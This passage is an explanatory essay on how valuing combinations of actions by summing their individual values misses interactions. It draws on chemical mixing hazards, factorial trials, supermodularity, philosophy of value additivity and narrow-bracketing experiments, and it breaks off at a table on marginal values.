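# Missed interactions when valuing combinations of individually benign actions

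## How a combination is valued by adding up its parts

A bathroom cleaner that contains bleach and a glass cleaner that contains ammonia are each safe when used as directed, but mixing them produces toxic gases called chloramines. The Georgia Department of Public Health warns in *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations* that products which are "safe when used alone" can become dangerous when mixed. The Washington State Department of Health lists the effects of breathing these gases in *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*, from coughing and watery eyes to pneumonia and fluid in the lungs.

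A person who judged each cleaner separately and added up the two judgements would expect a clean bathroom and no harm. Adding up is a common way to estimate the value of a set of actions in housework, medicine and chemical regulation, and it works as long as no action changes what another one does. When actions do change each other's results, the sum is wrong, and a plan made entirely of steps that are harmless on their own can do serious damage.

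### The terms and the formula

An action here is anything an agent can either do or leave undone. A combination is a set of actions that someone carries out together or within one plan. The actions need not be simultaneous, so wiping a sink with bleach and then with glass cleaner a few minutes later is a combination. An action's value is measured against a baseline, which is the situation including everything else that people are doing. An action's solo value is the change in value from adding only that action to the baseline. An action is benign if its solo value is zero or positive.

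Nobody has direct access to these values, so decisions rest on estimates. A value model is the function, learned or written down, that assigns estimated values to actions and combinations. It may be a table of risks in a regulator's handbook or a trained neural network. Additive valuation is one particular rule for such a model. For a combination S made up of the actions a₁, a₂, … aₙ, it sets

estimated value of S = v(a₁) + v(a₂) + … + v(aₙ)

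where v(a) is the value that the model assigns to the single action a.

Suppose using the bleach cleaner is worth 3 points to a household, using the ammonia cleaner is worth 2, and using both in the same small room is worth −20. Adding the two individual values gives 5, which overestimates the value of the pair by 25 points even though both individual values are correct. The difference between the value of a combination and the sum of its parts' individual values is called an interaction.

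Philosophers have argued about the same rule for more than a century. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, calls value additive if the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. He traces the standard warning against assuming this to G. E. Moore, who in 1903 described "organic unities" whose value differs from that sum. A knife and fork are a familiar example, since either is of limited use without the other. Brown thinks many alleged counterexamples are mistaken because they count an overlapping part twice. For example, a household that counts the value of both "clean the bathroom" and "clean the bathroom sink" has counted the sink twice, and no interaction is involved. He also shows that when the parts cannot exist on their own, one can nearly always find values for them that add up to whatever one already believed about the wholes, in which case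 accepting additivity doesn't require changing those beliefs.

Brown writes about intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, but his test also applies to actions. Most actions can be done alone. For example, a person can use the bleach cleaner without using the other one. An additive model therefore has to get three values right, one for each action alone and one for the pair, but it has only two numbers to fit them with. It can fit all three only if the actions don't interact.

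### Why people and machines add

The simplest reason to add up the parts is the number of combinations. Ten optional actions have 10 solo values but form 1,024 combinations, including 45 pairs, 120 triples and the choice of doing nothing. Each further option doubles the total. Twenty options make 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about two years to try at one a minute, day and night. An additive model can score all of them from 20 solo values.

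Testing every combination becomes impractical long before that point. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) reviews factorial trials, which randomly assign people to combinations of treatments. One of its examples, ENACT, tested six changes to the feedback that accompanies national audits of clinical care. Six changes make 64 combinations, but for logistical reasons the investigators tested only 32, with 638 participants.

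Adding up values also makes the best combination trivial to find, since it is simply every action whose value is positive. If all ten options are beneficial alone, the additive answer is to do all ten at once, which in all likelihood nobody has ever done. *Cleaning and Disinfectant Chemical Exposures and Temporal Associations with COVID-19* (2020) describes a woman who heard on the news that she should clean her groceries and soaked her produce in a sink filled with a bleach solution, vinegar and hot water. Bleach releases chlorine gas when mixed with an acid such as vinegar. She began to cough and wheeze, and an ambulance took her to hospital, where she improved and went home after a few hours. Her reasons for choosing the mixture are not on record, but adding up the ingredients' separate values would favor it, since each of the three has some use in cleaning.

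Information also tends to cover one action at a time. Labels and safety tests describe single products, and researchers often analyse even experiments that combine several actions as if the actions did not interact. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examines 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen relied on a statistical model that leaves out the interactions. This simpler model detects effects more easily if the interactions are zero, but gives incorrect inferences if they are not.

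The sum is often close enough. *Additivity and Interactions in Ecotoxicity of Pollutant Mixtures* (2015) reports that the usual argument for adding up toxicities in European chemical regulation is that synergism (a mixture doing more harm than its components' toxicities predict) is rare and that mixtures of many chemicals tend towards additivity. The review disputes both claims and cites work by Cedergreen that found synergism in nearly 30% of two-chemical mixtures outside the field of pesticides. Adding may still be the best available default when no one has data on a pair, but failures that frequent are hard to call negligible.

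People may also judge combinations by roughly adding up their parts. In experiments where people learn to predict an outcome from several cues, their answers are fitted well by linear models, which let each cue contribute its own weighted amount. *Precise/not precise (PNP)* describes one explanation: people hold a rule-like belief about each cue (fever points to pneumonia, for instance) and weigh the likely effects without an explicit formula. A good linear fit therefore does not prove that anyone is computing a sum. Byrnes, in *Valence & Normativity*, goes further and conjectures that the brain's learned guess about how good or bad a thought is depends roughly linearly on the thought's pieces. An apparent counterexample is that someone who hates an enemy can enjoy the thought of defeating him. Byrnes answers that innate drives override the learned guess in such cases, but concedes that he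 has not sorted out all the details. Some learning algorithms do add up component values by design.

### Benign against which baseline

Fisher, Kuschner and colleagues (2025), in *Chloramine/Chlorine Injury Treated with Noninvasive Positive Pressure Ventilation*, report on a healthy nine-year-old boy who urinated into a bucket containing bleach. Urine contains ammonia, so this made the same gas as in the bathroom example. Within minutes he had chest discomfort and was vomiting, and some hours later he was struggling to breathe. He reached the emergency department with an oxygen saturation of 78%, was admitted to paediatric intensive care, needed a machine to support his breathing for three days, and left hospital on the fourth. The physicians knew of no earlier documented case of severe harm from this mixture.

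The solo value of the boy's action depends on the background against which it is measured. It is zero or better against a toilet full of water, but a large negative number against a bucket of bleach. A claim that an action is benign is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the background.

The choice of baseline also affects how an accident is explained afterwards. In the invented numbers, the ammonia cleaner is worth 2 points in an untreated bathroom and −23 in one with bleach already on the tiles. An investigator who takes the untreated bathroom as the baseline will find two benign actions that interacted, while one who starts from the bleached bathroom will find a single harmful act. Both agree on the facts and on the total of −20. The difference matters most when different people check each action. Two flatmates who each test their own plan against an ordinary bathroom will both correctly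 conclude that it is benign, but neither will have checked what happens if both go ahead.

A version of this problem arises in clinical trials whenever patients may be taking another treatment. Walwyn and colleagues set out Kahan and colleagues' list of what "the effect of treatment A" could mean in a trial of two treatments. It could mean the effect of A if no patients receive treatment B, if all of them do, or if they receive B as they would in usual practice. It could also mean the effect of A and B together compared with neither. Each is a legitimate question with its own answer, and researchers who report one number for "the effect" have chosen one of these questions.

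Moral philosophers have debated the same point. James Rachels, as Brown recounts, described one man who drowns his cousin and another who finds his cousin drowning and stands by. Rachels judged the two equally bad and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan replied that arguments of this form rely on the assumption that a factor contributes the same amount in every setting, which he called the additive fallacy. His objection also applies to component values. Finding that a component makes no difference in one setting is not evidence that it makes none in every setting, unless one already has grounds for additivity.

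### Solo value and average effect

A model's number for an action may be the action's solo value, which requires comparing the baseline with and without the action. It may instead be the action's average effect across the combinations in which someone observed it.

In 1935, the statistician Frank Yates gave the average an exact definition for experiments in which every combination is equally common. With two treatments, A and B, the "main effect" of A is the mean of its effect without B and its effect with B. With three treatments, it is the mean of four effects of A, one for each combination of the other two. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) generalizes this to a weighted average of a factor's effects, each defined with all the other factors fixed at stated levels. The analyst may choose the weights, or they may just happen to reflect where the data came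 from.

If nothing interacts, an action's separate effects are all equal, so their average matches its solo value whatever the weights. Otherwise the average and the solo value can differ greatly. In the cleaning example, bleach is worth 3 points without ammonia in the room and −22 with it. The table shows the results when a model adds up solo values and when it adds up averages.

| Cleaner in use | Actual value | Sum of solo values | Sum of average effects, other cleaner present half the time | Sum of average effects, other cleaner present 1 time in 100 |
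|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach only | 3 | 3 | −9.5 | 2.75 |
| Ammonia only | 2 | 2 | −10.5 | 1.75 |
| Both | −20 | 5 | −20 | 4.5 |

The component values from the balanced experiment add up to exactly the right value for the pair, but they make two useful products look harmful. The sum is exact only because the design is balanced and has two factors. If the experiment includes a third treatment, Yates's algebra shows that the sum of two main effects differs from the value of that pair, taken without the third treatment, by the interactions that each of the two has with the third. The last column is closer to how people and machines usually learn. Most households that use bleach do so without ammonia, so the rare disasters barely move the averages. Every component value looks fine, and the estimate for the pair is nearly as wrong as the one from solo values.

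Investigators sometimes deliberately use an average in place of a solo value. ISIS-2, a trial that Walwyn and colleagues describe, randomised 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase (a drug that dissolves clots), aspirin, both or neither. The investigators wanted to know what each drug does alone. To use all the patients, they compared everyone who received streptokinase with everyone who did not, with aspirin takers in both groups, and did the same for aspirin. This allowed a smaller trial than three separate groups would have needed, but it gives the solo value only if the drugs do not interact. The investigators assumed no interaction and later wrote that the effects on vascular deaths "appeared to be additive", although they gave no details of the interaction.

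ISIS-2 included patients who took both drugs, so the assumption that the effects add up could be checked. For most combinations no such group exists, and the sum is the only estimate available. When is the sum misleading? Does searching for the combination with the highest sum make the problem worse, since the search covers so many combinations that nobody has tried?

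## What an interaction is and how to measure it

The sum of solo values goes wrong by exactly the size of the interaction, and anyone who can compare four situations can calculate that size. Write V(a and b) for the value of the situation in which someone carries out both actions, V(a) and V(b) for the situations with only one of them, and V(neither) for the baseline. The pairwise interaction is

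I(a, b) = V(a and b) − V(a) − V(b) + V(neither)

If the untreated bathroom counts as 0, the two cleaners give −20 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −25.

The final term adds back the value of the untreated bathroom, which V(a), V(b) and V(a and b) each include. Subtracting both V(a) and V(b) removes this baseline twice, while V(a and b) includes it only once. A household that scored the untreated bathroom at 50 would have 53 for bleach, 52 for ammonia and 30 for the pair. With the final term the interaction is still −25, but without it the result would be −75, which depends on the arbitrary 50. Brown makes the same point about sums of values in general, noting that changing a scale's unit leaves equalities between sums intact, but moving its zero does not.

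The formula also measures how much one action's effect changes when the other action is present. Bleach's effect drops by 25 points, from 3 to −22, when ammonia is in use. Ammonia's effect drops by the same amount when bleach is in use, so the formula gives no reason to blame one rather than the other.

Epidemiologists apply this formula to risks. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) give a version for risk ratios, where each ratio is the risk under one or both exposures divided by the risk under neither. The ratio for neither exposure is 1, so the interaction is the ratio for both exposures, minus the ratio for each one alone, plus 1. Since risk is bad, a positive result means extra harm.

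### Three actions and more

Suppose three nurses cover a ward that needs at least one of them on duty, and all three ask for the same day off. Each day off is worth 1 point, and an unattended ward is worth -13.

| Requests the manager approves | Actual value | Sum of solo values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 1 | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | −10 | 3 |

Every pair is fine, and every pairwise interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A manager who had checked all three pairs would still expect the triple to be worth 3. The missing quantity is the three-way interaction:

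I(a, b, c) = V(a, b and c) − V(a and b) − V(a and c) − V(b and c) + V(a) + V(b) + V(c) − V(none)

For the ward, the formula gives −10 − 6 + 3 − 0 = −13, the harm from leaving it unattended. The formula measures how much the interaction between a and b changes when c is added. A higher-order interaction is the part of the value of three or more actions together that remains after subtracting their solo values and all the smaller interactions among them.

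With n actions there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible interactions. Ten actions have 1,013, of which 848 involve four or more actions. Most may well be zero, but nobody can tell which from the solo values.

A risk factor can raise the risk of disease in one subgroup and lower it in another. According to *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020), such reversals are very rare with two risk factors and probably rare with three, but become more likely as the number of factors grows. Simple counting supports the last point. With two factors, each has an effect in two settings (the other factor is present or absent), while with ten factors each has an effect in 512 settings, and a reversal in any of them counts.

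### How the choice of scale matters

Suppose 1 in 100 people with neither of two exposures fall ill. The first exposure alone doubles the risk to 2 in 100, the second alone triples it to 3 in 100, and both together raise it to 6 in 100. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2 extra cases per 100 people. If we use the logarithm of the risk instead, the interaction is log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0, because the two effects multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

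*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics text, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated data points. The simulated outcome is the exponential of the sum of two inputs and random noise, so the inputs multiply each other's effects. A regression of the raw outcome on the inputs gives a statistically significant interaction. When the outcome's logarithm is used instead, the interaction is −0.018 with a p-value of 0.57, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

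If the two exposures together instead caused 4 cases per 100, there would be an interaction in the logarithm but not in the number of cases, since multiplying the separate effects would give 6. If each exposure has an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, evaluate the arguments for each scale. For decisions, the number of cases is usually a better scale than its logarithm, because two extra patients need two extra beds. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, quote the STROBE statement, a 2007 reporting guideline, which described a consensus that absolute risks suit public-health and clinical decisions better. Convenience alone is a poor reason to choose a scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) points out that taking the cube root of an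 outcome might remove an interaction, but the cube root might be hard to interpret unless the outcome is a volume. Pharmacologists make a related choice when they pick a reference model, such as Bliss or Loewe, for the expected combined effect of two drugs.

### A harm that no change of scale removes

Some interactions disappear when the scale changes. But when two benign actions make a harmful pair, the interaction provably remains under any change of scale that preserves the order of better and worse.

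Let f be any such change of scale, for example taking logarithms of positive values. Suppose that a and b are each at least as good as doing nothing, and that on the new scale they do not interact. Then

f(V(a and b)) − f(V(neither)) = [f(V(a)) − f(V(neither))] + [f(V(b)) − f(V(neither))]

Since f preserves order, neither bracket on the right is negative, so their sum isn't negative either. The pair therefore scores at least as high as doing nothing on the new scale, and hence on the old scale too. If the pair is actually worse than doing nothing, a and b must interact on the new scale for any order-preserving f.

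The argument extends to any number of actions, including the three nurses', because adding more brackets that aren't negative can't produce a negative total. It requires no numbers, only a ranking of each action and of the whole combination against doing nothing. A household can therefore be certain that its cleaners interact without putting a number on how bad a poisoned bathroom is.

Statisticians call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects add up. As *Interpretation of interaction* explains, an interaction is not removable if the effect reverses, as when a treatment on average helps men and harms women. The ammonia cleaner's effect reverses because it helps in one bathroom and harms in the other. Interactions with such a reversal are called "crossover" or "qualitative" interactions. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision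 Medicine* (2020) also counts an interaction as qualitative if an effect is present in one group and absent in another. This includes an action that has exactly zero value alone but does harm alongside something else.

### Three ways to get a bad whole from acceptable parts

A bad outcome from acceptable parts isn't proof of an interaction. The three cases in this table all end at −20.

| What went wrong | a alone | b alone | Both | Interaction |
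|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small harms accumulated | −10 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| The actions interacted | 3 | 2 | −20 | −25 |
| The model was wrong about b | 3 | −23, though the model assigned 2 | −20 | 0 |

In the accumulation case, a household might accept any job that loses it no more than 15 points. Both jobs pass that test separately but fail it together. Neither action is benign, since each has a negative solo value, and the household could have avoided the trouble by adding those values. In the mistaken-model case, the second bottle might be mislabelled and give off fumes by itself. The additive model works once that bottle's solo value is corrected. Only with an interaction can every solo value be right and their sum still be wrong. Trying b alone would distinguish the interaction from the mislabelled bottle, although a dangerous product is better tested in a laboratory.

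Accumulation is easy to confuse with interaction when a physical threshold is involved. A shelf that holds 20 kilograms can carry either of two 12-kilogram boxes but collapses under both. The weights add up, so there is no interaction in kilograms, but there is one in value. If storing a box is worth 1 point and a collapse leaves the owner at −10, the interaction is −10 − (1 + 1) = −12. The household's 15-point limit is different because it is only a decision rule. It changes which jobs the household accepts, but not the value of any job.

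A household with one bleach and one ammonia cleaner can treat dangerous mixtures as accumulation by giving each cleaner a danger score of 1 and banning any mixture whose total reaches a limit of 2. With two plain bleaches and two ammonia cleaners, no choice of scores and limit works. The household must ban mixing the first bleach with the first ammonia cleaner, and the second bleach with the second ammonia cleaner, so the four scores must total at least twice the limit. But it must also allow mixing the two bleaches, and mixing the two ammonia cleaners, because neither mixture produces chloramine, so the same four scores must total less than twice the limit. These requirements conflict, so the household needs a list of forbidden pairs instead.

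### Interaction in effects and in evaluation

Actions can interact because of what they cause, or because of how someone values what they cause. Bleach and ammonia cleaners interact in their effects, because they produce chloramine only when mixed. You could confirm this with a gas detector, without knowing anyone's preferences.

When two guests each bring a cake to a small dinner, their actions interact only in the host's evaluation, because the effects simply add up to two cakes. If either cake alone is worth 10 points to six diners and both together are worth 12, the interaction in value is 12 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −8. For a party of forty, it might be zero. Finding an interaction in effects takes an experiment or some knowledge of chemistry, while finding one in evaluation requires asking the people affected how they value the whole combination.

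Money is useful for studying evaluation because amounts of it simply add up. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to make two choices with imaginary money, after looking at both:

- A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and otherwise nothing.
- C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

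In the first choice 84% took A, and in the second 87% took D. Overall, 73% chose both A and D, and only 3% chose both B and C. A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while B and C together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. In decision theory terms, B and C "dominate" A and D, because they offer the same odds and leave the person $10 better off in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C.

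Adding up average dollars would have avoided the mistake, because B is worth $250 on average against $240 for A, and C and D are both worth −$750. But most people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, and the students applied those attitudes to each choice separately. An additive model that scores A above B and D above C must also score A and D together above B and C together, but nobody ranked them that way once the totals were visible.

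Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with real stakes and in a representative survey of the US public. "Narrow bracketing" is their term for making each decision without full regard to the others. The laboratory part involved 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. The researchers told them a day in advance that they would receive £22 for attending, partly so that any losses would feel like losing their own money. The table gives the share who chose the dominated pair.

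| Participants and stakes | Two separate choices | One choice among combined options |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, imaginary, up to $1,000 | 73% of 150 | 0% of 86 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, real, up to $20 | 60% of 126 | not tested |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory, real, up to £10 | 28% of 53 | 0% of 45 |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory, imaginary, up to £10 | 34% of 44 | not tested |
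| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory, imaginary, up to £1,000 | 54% of 48 | not tested |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, US survey, imaginary, up to $1,000 | 66% of 88 | 6% of 86 |

The rate varies considerably, and in the later laboratory it was less than half the original figure for real money. Tversky and Kahneman paid only one participant in ten and added a third gamble so that nobody would lose overall. The drop when people see the totals is much more stable, but it isn't universal. In another of the survey's problems, 29% still chose the dominated pair when the options were already combined, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. They also estimate that people make about 89% of these decisions separately, but their statistical model assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk.

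A person's risk premium for a gamble is its average payout minus the sure amount the person finds equally good. Gamble B is gamble D with $1,000 added to every result, so a consistent premium would be the same for both. Most participants gave up $10 of average payout to avoid the risk in B, but kept the risk in D even when avoiding it would not have lowered their average payout. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove more generally that whenever a fixed shift in a gamble's payouts changes a person's premium, two separate choices can be constructed that lead that person to a dominated pair. In one choice, the person accepts a sure amount that is just high enough to replace the version of the gamble they are more cautious about. In the other, they reject a sure amount that is just too low to replace the version they are bolder about. Reversing both answers would leave the same risk and more money. Only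 people whose premium never changes with such shifts are immune, and Rabin and Weizsäcker report that economists widely agree this is not the best description of people's preferences.

The students had both choices on one page and were told to look at both before answering. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people also frame many simultaneous decisions in real life independently, and thought that people would need computational aids to combine the choices in complex problems such as choosing an investment portfolio.

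### Whether value itself adds up

G. E. Moore called a whole an "organic unity" if its value differs from the sum of its parts' values. Organic unities include both sorts of interaction. Brown mentions a team of mediocre footballers who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists, which is an interaction in effects. He also describes a painting whose two halves contrast. The contrast may make the painting good, though neither half contains any on its own, so this interaction is in the evaluation.

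In an example inspired by Kant, which Brown takes from the philosopher Graham Oddie, happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown illustrates the ranking with 6 points for a happy virtuous person, 4 for an unhappy virtuous one, 2 for an unhappy vicious one and 0 for a happy vicious one. The interaction between virtue and happiness is 6 − 4 − 0 + 2 = 4. Someone who assumed additivity would object that happiness must make the same difference to both people. Shelly Kagan attacked that inference in *The additive fallacy* (1988).

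Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends additivity against such examples. He proposes that some things are valuable without further explanation, and that the value of a complete state of affairs is the sum of the values of these basic components. When the sum seems to fail, on his view, someone has left out a component. For example, he enjoys cycling and music but dislikes having both at once, because he can't focus on either, and he also cares about being able to focus. In the Kantian case, the missing component is people getting what they deserve. Brown's illustrative numbers fit this account well, since 4 points for virtue, 2 for getting what one deserves and none for happiness itself give the required totals of 6, 4, 2 and 0.

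This does not conflict with the proof about scales, because Schwarz replaces the parts and leaves the value of each whole unchanged. Brown reports Oddie's finding that this kind of repair, regrouping a case like Kant's into two new independent factors, fails when one of the four combinations is better than the other three, which are equal. By the same algebra, it fails when one is worse than three equal others, as with two actions that do nothing separately and cause harm together. Schwarz allows that if all else fails, one can treat the complete state as a single component. That always works, but it provides no way to value a new combination from its parts.

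Schwarz regards additivity as a constraint on how to think about value. He says it requires separability, which means that exchanging one component for another must move the total in the same direction whatever the other components are. Given some technical assumptions, separability guarantees that the components can be assigned numbers that add up to the total. He admits that he has read almost nothing on the topic and that the assumptions may fail. A reader's comment on his essay shows how. One assumption is, roughly, that if adjusting a single component can produce two values, it can also produce any value between them. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values form two separate "islands", and no adjustment can produce a value in the gap between them.

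Geoff Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* raises a similar problem for reasons. A bomb explodes if and only if its two switches are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains who don't know about each other each plan to flip one. People ought to panic if and only if exactly one villain gets past the guards. Suppose each villain's success adds some weight to the case for panic, and that villain's failure subtracts the same weight. If both succeed, people shouldn't panic, so the sum of the two weights must be negative. If both fail, minus that sum must also be negative, which is impossible.

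Defenders of additivity can reply, as Schwarz does, that the real reason to panic is the coming explosion and that the villains matter only because they cause it. Keeling concedes that this reply isn't obviously ad hoc, and turns to simpler cases. A shopper who needs beans and a scarf ought to enter a shop that sells either, while someone choosing a plant ought to buy it only if it both needs little water and flowers in summer. With two equal reasons, one present and one absent, the sum is exactly zero. If zero is enough to justify acting, additivity gives the right answer for the shop but the wrong one for the plant. If the sum must be above zero, it gets the plant right and the shop wrong. A threshold that varied between cases could fit both, but Keeling argues that it would not give an acceptable account of reasons.

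Someone choosing actions doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the values of actions may not add up even if the values of outcomes do. We can split the cleaning example into outcomes whose values are fully additive.

| Cleaner in use | Clean tiles | Clean glass | Toxic gas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bleach only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ammonia only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
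| Both | 3 | 2 | −25 | −20 |

Each row adds up exactly, as Schwarz would want. Applying the interaction formula to each column gives 0 for the tiles, 0 for the glass and −25 for the gas. Since the formula only adds and subtracts, the interaction between the two actions is the sum of the column interactions. That sum is zero only if the actions contribute separately to every outcome or if the column interactions cancel. A person cleaning a bathroom chooses which bottles to use and can't decline the gas separately. A value model that scores all three outcomes correctly will still misjudge the pair unless it predicts that using both bottles produces the gas.

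## Complements and substitutes

The two cleaners interact in only one of their three outcomes, the gas, so any description of how two actions interact has to specify the outcome. Two actions are complements for an outcome if together they produce more of it than the sum of what each produces alone, and substitutes if together they produce less.

The same two actions can be substitutes for one outcome and complements for another. One dog deters most burglars and a second deters few more, so getting the first dog and getting the second are substitutes for security. If each dog sleeps quietly when alone but the two keep each other barking all night, the same two actions are complements for noise.

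The labels are easy to mix up because harm counts as negative value. Two actions that are complements in producing a benefit are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, but if they are complements in producing a harm, the pair is worth less than that sum.

### From tea and lemon to supermodular functions

The economist Francis Edgeworth had the basic idea of complements in 1881, and Paul Samuelson reviewed its history in 1974. *The complementarity foundations of industrial organization* (Calciano, 2011) retells Samuelson's account with tea and lemon. With all other goods fixed, the two are complements if more of both adds more benefit than the sum of the separate gains from more tea and more lemon. Their interaction is then positive, and more tea makes extra lemon more desirable.

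This definition requires amounts of benefit that can be added and subtracted, and a change of scale can alter whether two inputs count as complements. Under an alternative definition based on prices, two inputs are complements if raising the price of one lowers the use of the other. Lenfant (2006), in *Complementarity and Demand Theory*, describes complementarity as one of the most debated concepts in the economics of the 1930s. Economists even had to ask whether y must be a substitute for x whenever x is a substitute for y. The two definitions are connected. Dziewulski and Quah note that if a firm's inputs raise each other's marginal productivity, a fall in the price of one never reduces demand for any of them.

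Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, return to Edgeworth's version because it also covers choices without prices, such as how a company organises its work. They use mathematics that Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott began developing in the 1960s and that Topkis first published in 1978. A value function V is supermodular if, for any two sets of actions A and B,

V(A ∪ B) − V(B) ≥ V(A) − V(A ∩ B)

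where A ∪ B contains every action in either set and A ∩ B only the actions in both. Each side is the gain from adding the same actions, those in A but not in B. The left side adds them to all of B, and the right side adds them only to the part of B that A shares. The gain from adding an action therefore never shrinks as other actions join the plan. If the inequality always runs the other way, V is submodular, and the gain never grows. For two single actions, supermodularity means that the interaction is zero or positive.

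Milgrom and Roberts explain that when a function is supermodular, making every change at once gains at least as much as the sum of the separate gains. By the same reasoning, when the function is submodular, the combination gains at most that sum, and its true value may be far lower, as with the three nurses' days off.

Milgrom and Roberts also point out that one can check supermodularity one pair of choices at a time, holding the others fixed. The check has to cover every setting of the other choices. For example, two nurses' days off do not interact when the third nurse is at work, but their interaction is −13 when the third is away. With ten optional actions, each of the 45 pairs has 256 settings of the other eight, so a full check takes 11,520 comparisons.

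The labels also depend on what counts as doing an action. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, give the example of two firms that each decide how much to produce, where more output from one makes extra output less profitable for the other. If we measure the second firm's choice by how little it produces, the two choices change from substitutes to complements. Similarly, using bleach and using ammonia have an interaction of −25, while using bleach and keeping ammonia out of the room have one of +25. With three firms whose outputs are all substitutes, relabelling can't remove every negative interaction, because at least two firms will have their scales either both reversed or both unchanged, and those two remain substitutes.

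### What adding gets wrong in each case

The table gives an invented example of each case, counting only the outcome in question.

| Relation | The two actions | First alone | Second alone | Both | Sum | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements for a benefit | Buying a lamp, buying its bulb | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 too low |
| Substitutes for a benefit | Setting an alarm clock, setting another | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 too high |
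| Substitutes for a harm | Leaving the front door unlocked, leaving the back door unlocked | −10 | −10 | −10 | −20 | 10 too low |
| Complements for a harm | Lending out the house key, leaving the spare at work | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 too high |

In the lamp and bulb example, adding the separate values leads people to pass up something good. The loss can be larger if each action is harmful alone. Suppose new machines alone would leave a factory 2 points worse off, new training alone would do the same, and both together would leave it 6 points better off. A manager who adds the separate values gets −4 and rejects the best plan. Milgrom and Roberts use this pattern to interpret foreign attempts to copy Japanese business practices. Copying single features often failed, while some attempts to adopt many at about the same time succeeded. They do not test this interpretation, so the failures may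 have had other causes.

The second alarm clock usually wastes only effort or money. If it costs 3 points to buy, adding the clocks' separate values gives an expected gain of 7, but the actual result is a loss of 3. The same mistake is dangerous when the benefit is protection. Suppose a sailor packs two flares from the same damp box. Each flare alone is worth 10 points, and the pair is also worth 10, because either both will light or neither will. A sailor who counts the pair as 20 points might accept a crossing whose danger is worth −15, expecting a net result of 5 and getting −5.

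Adding the separate harms of the two unlocked doors counts one burglary twice. This makes people too cautious about leaving both unlocked, but it also makes a partial fix look effective. Judging by the sum, locking only the front door would reduce the harm by 10 points, but it doesn't reduce it at all because the burglar can use the back door.

The keys example is the most dangerous for someone deciding whether to go ahead. The value of each action alone is correct but doesn't reflect the harm of combining them, so the person discovers that harm only when locked out. In the burglary example, someone who counts the harm twice at least knows that a burglary is possible.

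### Redundant pairs and spoiled pairs

A negative interaction in value doesn't by itself show that doing both actions is a mistake. Compare three pairs:

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarm clocks | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| A snack just before dinner, and dinner | 1 | 10 | 5 | −6 |
| Bleach cleaner and ammonia cleaner | 3 | 2 | −20 | −25 |

The alarm clocks are a redundant pair, meaning that the two together are worth at least as much as the better one alone. Setting both wastes at most the effort of setting the second. The snack spoils the dinner, so the pair is worth less than dinner alone but more than the snack alone. Using the cleaners together is worse than using either one alone, and worse than leaving the bathroom dirty. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the value of the pair with the value of each member. The size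 of the interaction is not enough, because the snack does damage with a smaller interaction than the harmless second clock has.

That comparison has to be made in both directions. Yildiz's lecture slides, *Supermodularity*, include a weaker kind of complementarity in which doing one activity does not turn the other from profitable to unprofitable. Calciano calls this ordinal complementarity. It still holds after any order-preserving change of scale, but it isn't symmetric. For example, dinner is worth having with or without the snack, while the snack is worth having only without the dinner. Someone who asked only whether dinner was still worthwhile after the snack would see no problem. Calciano gives an algebraic example in which two activities are substitutes by the numerical definition and complements by the ordinal one, so the word "complements" alone can be ambiguous.

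### Valuing each action by the difference it makes

An obvious fix is to assign each action its marginal value, which is the difference it makes given everything else that people actually do. With two actions, the marginal value of one is the value of both minus the value of the other alone.

Two pairs of actions might each cause a harm of 10. In the first pair, two people each put a dose of poison in the same drink, and either dose alone would be lethal. In the second, two people each add an ingredient that is harmless by itself, and the ingredients react to form the poison.

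| Pair | Actual harm | Solo harms | Sum | Marginal harms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient poisons | 10 | 10 and 10 | 20 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Two inert ingredients | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 10 and 10 | 20 |

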